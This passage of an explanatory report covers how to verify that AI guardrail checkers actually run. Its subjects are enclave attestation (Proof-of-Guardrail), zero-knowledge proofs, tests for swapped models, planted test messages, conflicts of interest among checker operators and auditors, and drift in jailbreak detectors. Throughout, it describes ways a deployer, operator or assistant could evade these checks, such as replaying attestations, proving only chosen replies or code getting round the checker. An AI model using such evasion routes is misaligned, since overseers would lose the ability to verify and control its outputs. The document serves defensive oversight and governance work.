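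Attestation lets the company prove that a particular public checker ran while keeping the rest of its system private. If the company published the whole system, competitors would see its code and instructions.

### Hashes, enclaves and signatures

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file or text. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A 64-character hash can therefore identify a whole program. But a deployer could publish the hash of one program and run another, so someone other than the deployer has to compute the hash of the running program.

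Protected hardware makes this possible. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a server where the deployer can start a program but cannot read or change its memory afterwards. As the program loads, the platform computes its hash, called a measurement. On AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the measurement has several parts. Its *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate hashes for the complete image file, the operating system's core and the application.

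The platform then signs the measurement with a private key that the deployer can't access. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from AWS or, on other hardware, from a genuine Intel or AMD chip. The program in the enclave can also supply extra data, such as the hash of a reply, for the platform to include in the signed document.

### Proof-of-Guardrail step by step

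Researchers at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California presented Proof-of-Guardrail in March 2026. It works as follows.

1. The deployer loads a public "wrapper" program into an enclave. The wrapper contains the checker, its settings and the code that passes messages through it. The platform records the wrapper's measurement, m.
2. The deployer adds its private assistant. The platform has already taken the measurement, so the assistant does not affect m and can stay secret.
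3. A user sends a message, x. The wrapper runs the assistant and applies the checker to the message, the assistant's tool calls and the reply, r.
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the platform signs a document containing m and d.
5. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that m matches the published wrapper, and that d matches the message and the reply on the screen.

If all three checks succeed, the published wrapper handled this reply, and anyone can read its code to see how it uses the checker's verdict. The investment company could not disable its fact checker or loosen the settings without changing m.

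The researchers built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a Telegram bot. When they tampered with it, verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the checker's code, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered replies. These tests mainly confirm that the software works as designed, since the cryptography should expose any such change.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added delay |
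|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with web search | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Creating the attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and the user needed 5 milliseconds to verify it. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8. The ratio is so high because the ordinary version fits on a tiny server, while an enclave has to hold the operating system and all the supporting software in memory. Neither price includes the language models, which ran elsewhere.

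### What a valid proof leaves open

The checker's model also ran elsewhere. The wrapper sent each text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the measurement covered the code that made the call but not the model. The wrapper can confirm that it reached OpenRouter, but the user still has to trust OpenRouter to run the right model.

Putting the guard model inside the enclave would close this gap, but a large model needs a graphics processor (GPU) that supports enclaves. The slowdown is now small if the operator configures the software well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a 1% to 3% drop in text processed per second, compared with 30% to 40% for standard software without their adjustments. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

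A proof also doesn't make the checker more accurate. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe items, and 41% of its flags were wrong. A harmful reply can therefore come with a valid proof. The checker's code has to be public, so a dishonest deployer can study its weaknesses and design an assistant that gets past it. For these reasons, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* warns against advertising the system as proof of safety. It also recommends that deployers add only text instructions to the wrapper, because an assistant that can run its own code inside the enclave might find a way around the checker.

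Deployers can also choose which replies get a proof. The Telegram bot supplied one when a user asked for it or when the assistant judged the question important. Because a proof for one reply is no evidence about the others, a dishonest deployer could use the checked assistant for people who ask for a proof in their message and an unchecked one for everybody else. To prevent this, the user's software has to require a proof with every reply and hide any reply that lacks one.

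Finally, the user has to trust the platform. AWS both runs the server and signs the attestation. This works for a user who distrusts a small deployer but trusts Amazon. It wouldn't work for a user who distrusts Amazon as the deployer, because Amazon would be signing the attestation about its own checker.

The main danger with Intel and AMD chips is someone who can open the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used less than $1,000 of equipment to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys used to sign attestations from Intel servers whose security status was fully up to date. They could then sign false attestations, and they ran GPU programs without any protection while still passing Nvidia's check. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope for their products. A deployer that keeps its own servers has this physical access,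 so its proofs are more convincing if an unrelated company hosts the machines.

### Other kinds of evidence

| Method | What a good result shows | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The published checker handled this reply | The hardware maker or cloud provider |
| Attestable audit | The model in use got a certain score on a test | The hardware maker or cloud provider, and the test |
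| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced this output from this input | The mathematics and the software that implements it |
| Test for a swapped model | The service answers like the model it claims to use | That the service treats test questions like any others |
| Planted messages | The service blocks what the named checker would block | That the service treats test messages like any others |

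The first three need the deployer's cooperation, while an outsider can run the last two alone.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove how a model performed on a test. An auditor loads the test into an enclave and the model's owner loads the model. Neither sees the other's files, so the owner cannot train the model on the test questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, each reply comes with an attestation that links it to that model and score. For a guard model, this would supply the evidence of accuracy that Proof-of-Guardrail lacks. The owner would have to repeat the audit after every change to the model, because the hash would no longer match.

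Schnabl and colleagues tried this on ordinary processors with a compressed version of a small Llama model. They report that it cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but that figure leaves out the enclave. By their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on a GPU, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $5.80 in the enclave, so the full system costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expected a version using GPUs with enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest it could now be much cheaper.

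**Zero-knowledge proofs** need no special hardware. The model's owner produces a mathematical proof that a specific model turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the model's weights. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the owner must still reveal the model's architecture.

The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 147.7 seconds to produce a proof for 64 tokens, more than 1,500 times as long as the 0.095 seconds the same machine took to generate them. *DiFR* (2025) estimates that for a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters, proving each token separately would take 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

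A guard model that answers with one word is a much easier case because the proof covers only one pass over the text. Proofs are also getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system designed for proofs of training, handled 512 tokens in 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. That is still too slow to prove each verdict before the user sees the reply. A deployer could instead publish hashes of all its checker's verdicts and later prove a random sample that an outsider chooses.

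Faster schemes are less secure. The scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system, but it does not rest on the usual cryptographic assumptions. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four vendors, found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs for AI models, and rated the method as still needing research and development.

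**Tests for a swapped model** look for statistical differences in a service's answers. Language models asked to pick a random number tend to have favourites, and these differ from model to model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, put five such questions to a service 50 times each. They compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted copy of the model. For each question j, a standard test gives pⱼ, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services run the same model. They combine the five results as

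T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], p = ½ − arctan(T)/π,

and treat p ≤ 0.05 as evidence of a mismatch. Suppose one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5. T is then about 64 and p about 0.005, so a single revealing question is enough.

For the four models examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. Each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, plus 6 to 96 cents for the stored answers, which later audits can reuse.

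Compressed copies of the same model are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of full models from that of compressed copies, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Another of their tests failed when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy. Honest changes can also cause false alarms. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of real swaps and 8% of small changes to a model's randomness setting, but also 61% of cases in which the same model had reasoned for more or less time.

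Users can't easily apply these tests to a checker, because they see only whether it blocked something. A deployer that rents a guard model can apply them to its supplier, and has reason to, because *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found evidence that some resellers sell access to one model and supply another. Asking for random numbers won't work on a guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", but the deployer could compare the guard's scores on borderline texts with those from a downloaded copy of the declared model.

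An outsider can test the whole service with **planted messages**. If the named checker is public, the outsider can run a copy, collect harmless messages that it wrongly flags with high confidence, and send them to the service. The assistant would normally answer these messages, so an answer suggests that the checker did not run. Dangerous messages work less well because the assistant might refuse them by itself.

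If the deployer skips the checker for a randomly chosen share s of messages, the chance that an outsider's n test messages are all checked is (1 − s)ⁿ. Detecting skipped checks with 95% confidence takes 29 test messages if the deployer skips 10% of messages, and 299 if it skips 1%. This requires little more than a subscription and some time. But Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can recognise well-known test questions and handle them properly while cheating on the rest. The outsider therefore needs new messages that resemble ordinary traffic. Even then, a different checker that blocks the same messages would pass the test.

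### What a buyer should ask to see

A company buying an assistant should first ask for the wrapper's source code and build instructions. The buyer, or a specialist it hires, can then compute the measurement independently. Comparing an attestation with the measurement on the seller's website shows only that the seller is running the program it measured, which might not contain the checker.

Next, the buyer should send its own message and inspect the attestation that comes back. AWS warns that an enclave started in debug mode produces all-zero measurements, which can't be used to verify the program. The signed hash should cover both the user's message and the reply. The Telegram bot's hash covered only the reply, so someone could place a genuine "No, don't invest" under a different question and the proof would still be valid.

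The attestation should also include a random number that the buyer chose for that request. Otherwise, after removing the checker, the seller could reuse an old attestation whenever the same message and reply came up again. AWS says the certificate behind its attestations expires after three hours, which still leaves time for reuse. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft internet standard by Tsyrulnikov (2026), requires the random number to come from the party doing the checking. Its receipts do not cover GPUs, so a buyer whose guard model runs on a GPU also needs the GPU's attestation.

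The buyer also needs to know who runs the server, where it is and which chip it uses. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root signing secret from AMD's first generation of chips with this type of enclave, so a locked data centre does not sufficiently protect those chips. For chips vulnerable only to physical attacks, Sakurai (2026) proposes in *TEE Anchor* that the hosting organisation sign a certificate for each processor's unique number. The buyer can then confirm that an attestation came from one of that organisation's machines. This check adds about 5 milliseconds to verification. The buyer still relies on the organisation to keep intruders away from the server.

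Finally, the seller should report what share of last month's replies carried a valid proof, and the checker's error rates on traffic like the buyer's. Those rates should be measured on the version that the attestation identifies. Every update to the wrapper changes the measurement, so the contract should give the buyer notice and time to read the new code before the buyer's software accepts it. If a seller can't provide attestations, the buyer can still ask for the right to send planted messages without warning.

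## Keeping the checker's operator independent of the company it checks

An operator can run the checker it promised and still be lenient toward the company it checks. Suppose a company hires an outside firm to run the checker on its assistant, so that users, insurers or a regulator will trust the product. The company chooses the firm, pays it and can replace it next year. The firm has a reason to be lenient, because the company is more likely to renew the contract if the firm reports fewer problems. Unlike leniency between related models, this commercial collusion can happen even if the checker and the assistant have no technical connection.

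Commercial collusion can happen without a bribe or even an agreement. Users complain to the company about false alarms, but most missed violations go unnoticed. The operator therefore gets many requests to loosen the checker and few to tighten it, and each change may look like ordinary tuning.

The conflict of interest matters most when someone other than the paying company relies on the verdicts. A bank that buys a checker only to prevent problems with its own assistant wants accurate verdicts, so it has little reason to reward leniency.

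### Tirole's model

Tirole (1985) analysed this problem with three parties in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986. An agent does work, a principal pays for it but cannot observe it well, and a supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal. In one example, a worker makes parts and an engineer tests a sample of them. The factory owner can't tell good parts from faulty ones, so wants to base the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

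If the owner can see every payment, a fixed wage for the engineer solves the problem. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner gets honest reports for the price of the wage.

Fixed pay stops working once the worker and the engineer can secretly exchange favours. The worker loses money for every fault the engineer reports, so both are better off if the engineer hides the faults and the worker shares the savings with him. In this example, the reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. For convenience, Tirole treats the hidden favours as money, but he expects most of them to take other forms. For a checker's operator, they could include a consulting contract, early access to a new model or a recommendation to other customers.

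Tirole argues that long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, which helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. The supervisor can still be useful if the principal observes a result that depends on the true quality of the work. For instance, the owner could tie the engineer's pay to the number of parts that customers send back.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a case in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. A checker's operator could collude this way by agreeing never to examine an important customer's traffic. This is harder to prove than misreporting a finding, such as by deleting a flag, because no record of a violation exists.

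For an AI checker, the public is the principal, the checker's operator is the supervisor, and the company that offers the assistant is the agent. The public starts in a weaker position than Tirole's factory owner because the company usually pays the operator openly.

### When leniency pays

A simple condition captures the operator's choice. Let B be what the operator gains from leniency, q the chance that somebody detects it, and P the penalty if they do. Leniency pays when

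B > q × P.

Suppose an operator can secure a $200,000 contract by being lenient, but loses $1,000,000 if it is caught. Honesty is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is more than 20%, since 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000.

An operator gains the whole contract by being lenient only if honesty would certainly lose it. If honesty lowers the chance of renewal from 100% to 70%, leniency gains the operator $60,000 on average, and a detection rate above 6% is enough to deter it. Making it harder for the customer to dismiss an honest operator therefore reduces the temptation to be lenient, just as a higher fine does.

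The penalty can't exceed what the operator has to lose. A small firm with $250,000 in assets and no other customers can't pay a million-dollar fine, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 80% to deter it. If the firm had less than $200,000 to lose, even certain detection would not deter it. A larger firm with many customers has more at stake, provided those customers learn about the leniency and care about it.

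Inspections can also miss leniency. If an inspector reviews the operator in 40% of years and recognises leniency half the time, the chance of detection is 20% a year, which is the break-even point in the example.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

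The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and almost nobody checked the auditors' work. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Many audits cost less than collecting the measurements would have, so auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements.

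All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly put half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
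- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

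The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also closed 50% to 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat measurements. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each one's reports under the two systems, so it came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

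The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Copying only the flat fee or only the random assignment might not produce the same result.

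### What carries over to AI checkers

Repeat checks are the easiest part to copy. If the operator keeps complete logs, a second firm can judge the same stored conversation under the same version of the policy, without sending anyone to a site. A factory's emissions, by contrast, change between visits, so an honest auditor and an honest inspector may get different readings.

The second firm also needs to agree with the first about what counts as a violation, and the comparison with Gujarat is weakest here. A pollution limit is a number, so two competent laboratories can check it by measuring the same substance. But applying a rule against manipulation or dangerous advice requires judgement, so an operator caught passing a bad message can always say that it read the rule differently.

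Operators and their reviewers can partly solve this by agreeing on a set of clear violations in advance and mixing new examples like them into the traffic. If an honest operator misses 17% of such examples and a lenient one misses 30%, about 60 planted violations would expose the lenient operator four times out of five, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest one. If leniency raises the miss rate only to 20%, the same test needs about 1,000 examples. The test can therefore deter serious leniency with few examples, but it will often miss a slightly raised threshold. It also provides little information about borderline cases, where most of the disagreement lies.

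A central fund is also possible, for example one financed by a fee on every company that offers an assistant. Random assignment is harder because a checker's operator has to connect its software to the assistant, learn the product and keep the service running all year, while a pollution auditor needs only a few days at a plant. Replacing the operator every year would be expensive and could cause outages, but keeping it for ten years creates the long relationship that Tirole warned about. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator stay for several years while someone else randomly assigns the firm that rechecks its verdicts.

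Gujarat also had a regulator that punished plants when it had evidence. Accurate verdicts on an assistant will change a company's behaviour only if somebody with power over the company acts on them.

### Proposed standards for auditors

Most work on independence in AI concerns auditors, who periodically examine a developer's safety practices, rather than operators, who check individual exchanges. Both have the same problem with payment, so a buyer can apply rules written for auditors to operators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, and some co-authors work for groups that already test models for developers.

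One proposal calls for auditors to verify safety claims with access to confidential information, including staff interviews and the internal workings of models. Under it, lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Auditing firms would keep consulting strictly separate from auditing. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the company.

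Brundage and colleagues also say that payment must not depend on the result, like the fixed wage in Tirole's factory. They recognise that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. Access matters a great deal in this field because developers take part in most outside testing voluntarily, and may not let a tester that embarrasses them examine their next model.

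In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least ten of them to stay within the 10% limit, or seven for 15%. Few companies build the most advanced models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for auditors of those companies. A firm that runs checkers for banks, shops and hospitals doesn't need a higher limit, because it can find hundreds of customers.

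Brundage and colleagues consider several other sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a particular reason to want accurate reports, since they pay when they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence on these arrangements, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one, though they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

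Another of their proposals would create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen US company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeat audits would bring Gujarat's approach to AI, but they require standards, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria. They also estimate that the specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI, so there may be few qualified people to repeat the work.

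### What has become law

US states have started to enact parts of these proposals. Several use the term "independent verification organisation" for a private body that assesses AI systems with the state's approval.

| Place | Measure | Status by December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Yearly audits of the largest developers from January 1, 2028 |
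| California | SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | State criteria for verification organisations by January 1, 2028; use is voluntary |
| California | AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026 | Public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 |
| Virginia | SB 384 / HB 797 | Signed in April 2026 | Study of a possible verification system |
| Connecticut | HB 5222 | Legislature passed it in May 2026 | Voluntary pilot |
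| US Congress | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Would license verification organisations and require two audits a year |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that doesn't get an audit can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

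The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before it was signed, forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents but lets the developer ban note-taking and impose confidentiality. The developer then redacts and publishes the report. The section on audits does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor.

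Apart from the ban on financial interests and payment by result, this arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one. Auditors in Illinois also mainly test whether a developer follows its own safety plan and the law's reporting rules. If the plan names a checker as a safeguard, an auditor should find out whether the developer uses it. But a developer that promises a weak checker and runs it as promised could pass.

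California's SB 813 is voluntary for companies, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The office says the law takes effect on January 1, so California has not yet approved any organisation under it. The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to consider whether an applicant is free from the assessed company's control and manages its conflicts of interest. The assessed company can pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Approved organisations must report changes in their funding every year, and the state must set procedures for suspending them.

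Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with California law. The legislature weakened one safeguard before the bill was signed. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The signed law bans job negotiations only while the auditor is working on the audit, though it also has a general rule against relationships that would impair independence. An auditor may therefore still have an incentive to write a favorable report in the hope of a job offer soon afterward.

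The other measures do less so far. Virginia's law only requires a legislative commission to evaluate the idea of verification organisations. Fathom (2026), which promotes such organisations and sponsored SB 813, announced the signing, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the measure as enacted. Fathom reports that Connecticut's pilot would have expert organisations assess products against safety standards the state sets.

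None of the three states with signed laws assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund. Some developers have supported going further, including Anthropic, which in June 2026 proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators and general freedom for them to publish criticism as long as they protected confidential information. The proposal appears in *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill.

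### Competition and legal protection

Letting several verifiers compete should encourage better methods and keep one firm's mistakes from affecting the whole industry. But if the assessed company chooses its verifier, verifiers may compete by being cheap and lenient. This happened in Gujarat, where an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests the same danger. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

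Competition among verifiers does less damage if someone other than the assessed company chooses the verifier. An insurer would want the one whose reports best predict losses. A regulator could also let verifiers compete on price while rechecking a sample of everyone's work and expelling the worst firms. California could use its power to suspend verification organisations for this, but only if it has the staff to find bad audits. Standardised contracts also help, because they prevent a company from shopping for an auditor who asks for less access.

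Legal protection for certified companies can make it more profitable for a checker to be lenient. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing over an injury or property damage proved otherwise.

The argument for this protection is that audits cost money and expose embarrassing facts, so companies need a reason to volunteer. A developer that passes a demanding audit can also fairly claim to have been careful. But a court would have granted the same presumption to a developer that passed an easy audit. Suppose the presumption saves a developer $5 million in expected damages. The developer could offer a lenient verifier several million dollars in future business and still come out ahead. A $1 million penalty would not deter the verifier even if detection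 were certain.

The signed law drops the presumption. An audit under a state-identified standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. A developer can still show the audit to a court, and the injured person can answer that it was a poor one. A careful audit can therefore count for more than a weak one, although judges and juries may struggle to tell them apart.

Auditors may need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer could sue over an honest but damaging report, and that small auditors would avoid the riskiest systems. They favour protecting auditors who follow good practice, but warn against a rule that leaves neither the developer nor the auditor responsible for harm.

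Business groups object that the state is relying on a profession that barely exists. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes complaints from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations about missing audit standards, too few resources and the lack of proper rules for auditors' conduct. TechNet, one of the associations, also fears that each state will set different requirements. The groups represent companies that would face the audits, but Brundage and colleagues agree with them that criteria are missing. Until those criteria exist, readers can learn no more from a certificate than from the report behind it.

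### Evidence of independence

Anyone who relies on an outside checker can ask its operator for the following evidence:

- Ownership: a list of owners and major investors, including any stake held by the company being checked or by its affiliates. Senior reviewers should own no shares in that company. The operator should also disclose favours such as free computing power or early access to models.
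- Share of revenue: the percentage that comes from the company and its affiliates, with consulting included. A share above 10% to 15% calls for an explanation and for stronger safeguards elsewhere.
- Appointment and dismissal: who chose the operator, how long the contract lasts and who can end it early. An insurer, regulator or user representative should have to approve an early dismissal. The company should name its previous operators and explain why they left.
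- Access to logs: proof that the operator receives complete records directly from the system and not a selection made by the company. A second firm, which the company did not choose, should be able to draw a random sample and recheck the verdicts. The operator should show the results of the latest recheck.
- Right to publish: a contract that lets the operator publish error rates, refusals of access and the company's requests to loosen the checker. The company can correct factual errors and protect private data or security details, but it should not be able to veto the conclusions.

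## Detecting drift after launch

Drift is any change over time in what a checker catches. It can come from changes to the checker or its surroundings, so error rates can change after launch even if nobody touches the checker. Operators easily miss drift because a checker that no longer detects an attack raises no error, and the people it fails to protect seldom know there was a check.

### Why the number of flags is a weak signal

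The checker for the assistant with 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 1,000 of them harmful, flags about 4,826 a day. That number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √4,826, or 69. If the checker's miss rate rises from 17% to 30%, it catches 700 harmful exchanges a day instead of 830, so its daily flags fall by 130. That is less than two standard deviations, and an operator looking at a chart of daily flags would take it for a quiet day. Weekends, holidays and news events make the fall even harder to see.

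Over a month, the operator could see the lower average but still couldn't tell whether the checker had gotten worse. An improvement in the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.387% would also remove 130 flags a day. Growth in harmful traffic can also cancel the fall. If harmful exchanges rise from 1,000 to 1,186 a day, a checker that misses 30% of them still catches 830, but the number it misses has more than doubled, from 170 to 356.

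A test set gives a much clearer signal. The operator keeps 1,000 items that people have labelled harmful and runs the checker on them. If the miss rate rises from 17% to 30%, the checker catches 700 items instead of 830. The standard deviation of that count is √(1,000 × 0.83 × 0.17), or about 12, so the fall is about 11 standard deviations. Even with 100 items, the fall would be about 3.5 standard deviations. False alarms need a larger set because they are rare. At a rate of 0.4%, 10,000 acceptable items produce about 40 flags, and a doubling to 80 would be clear. With 1,000 items, the same doubling would be from four to eight, which could be chance.

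A fixed test set can also fail to reveal drift. If misses rise because users have found a new way of asking, an unchanged checker will still catch 830 of the same 1,000 items. The right response depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Verdicts on a fixed test set | Daily flags | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | Stay the same | May hardly move | Label recent messages and retrain the checker |
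| The assistant | Stay the same, unless the checker reads the assistant's internal numbers | May jump on the day of the update | Label replies from the new version and retest |
| The checker | Change | May jump on the day of the update | Return to the old version if the results are worse |
| The policy or its reading | Some labels become wrong | May hardly move | Relabel the set and retest |
| The assistant, through training on the checker's verdicts | Stay the same | Fall | Have people judge the assistant's new replies |

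### New kinds of messages

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector to find jailbreaks, which are messages written to get around an assistant's refusals. They used one month of chatbot messages from 2023 for training and tested the detector on the months that followed. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Weekly retraining prevented most of this, even though the detector labelled the new messages itself. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining cut the false negative rate from 4% to 0.3%. The method works while attacks change gradually but fails on a completely new attack, which the detector may label as harmless and then learn from. For those cases, Piet and colleagues separate a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attach the jailbreak to known harmful questions, and check whether a language model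 answers them. This found some new attacks that the retrained detector had missed. They assumed attackers didn't know about the detector, so a checker that people are actively probing could get worse faster.

Other monitors look for changes in a classifier's behaviour without labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared each classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference. The monitor detected 86.8% of the artificial shifts, but most of those shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a far bigger change than most operators will see. On mixed production traffic, it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms unless Leong first recalibrated it on representative messages.

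Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead trained a small probe to estimate from a guard model's internal numbers how likely each verdict was to be wrong. They then mixed new categories of harm into the traffic at a rising rate. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic. In the example above, only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, so a new attack would have to become over 100 times as common as all existing harm to trigger such an alarm. Such monitors are therefore much better at detecting a sudden flood of attacks than rare, serious harm.

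After each repair in their experiment, Sandoval and Topcu added the latest attack to the traffic that the monitor treated as normal. In two of five sequences of attacks, a later attack then raised no alarm. An operator who resets the baseline after every incident should also keep comparing results with the baseline from launch.

### Updates to the assistant

A new version of the assistant can change the replies the checker sees, including how many are harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that further training on harmless mathematics, medical questions or general instructions weakened models' refusals. If the assistant in the example produced twice as many harmful replies, a checker with an unchanged miss rate would let through 340 a day instead of 170. It would also raise 830 more flags a day, which the operator would notice. A new version that words its harmful replies in ways the checker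 is less likely to recognise is more dangerous, because misses rise without any increase in flags.

Companies that rent their assistant may not know when it changes. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models every two weeks to repeat the same Wikipedia passages on 421 topics. They also sent the passages to OpenAI's moderation service. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages related to Israel, with no announced change. A company can use the same method with passages from its own field.

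Checkers that read the assistant's internal numbers, such as the probe in Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers, are the most dependent on which version of the assistant is running. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on such numbers and then disturbed them. The classifier's ability to rank harmful text above harmless text fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched confidence alone might have noticed little.

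Sahoo and colleagues sensibly advise retraining such classifiers at every model update, but they tested artificial noise, so their result doesn't show how much a real update matters. They describe the noise as a turn of about one degree, but one of their formulas adds independent noise of the stated size to each of 896 numbers, which would produce a turn of about 30 degrees. An operator can measure the effect of a real update by running the old probe on the new assistant before release.

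### Updates to the checker

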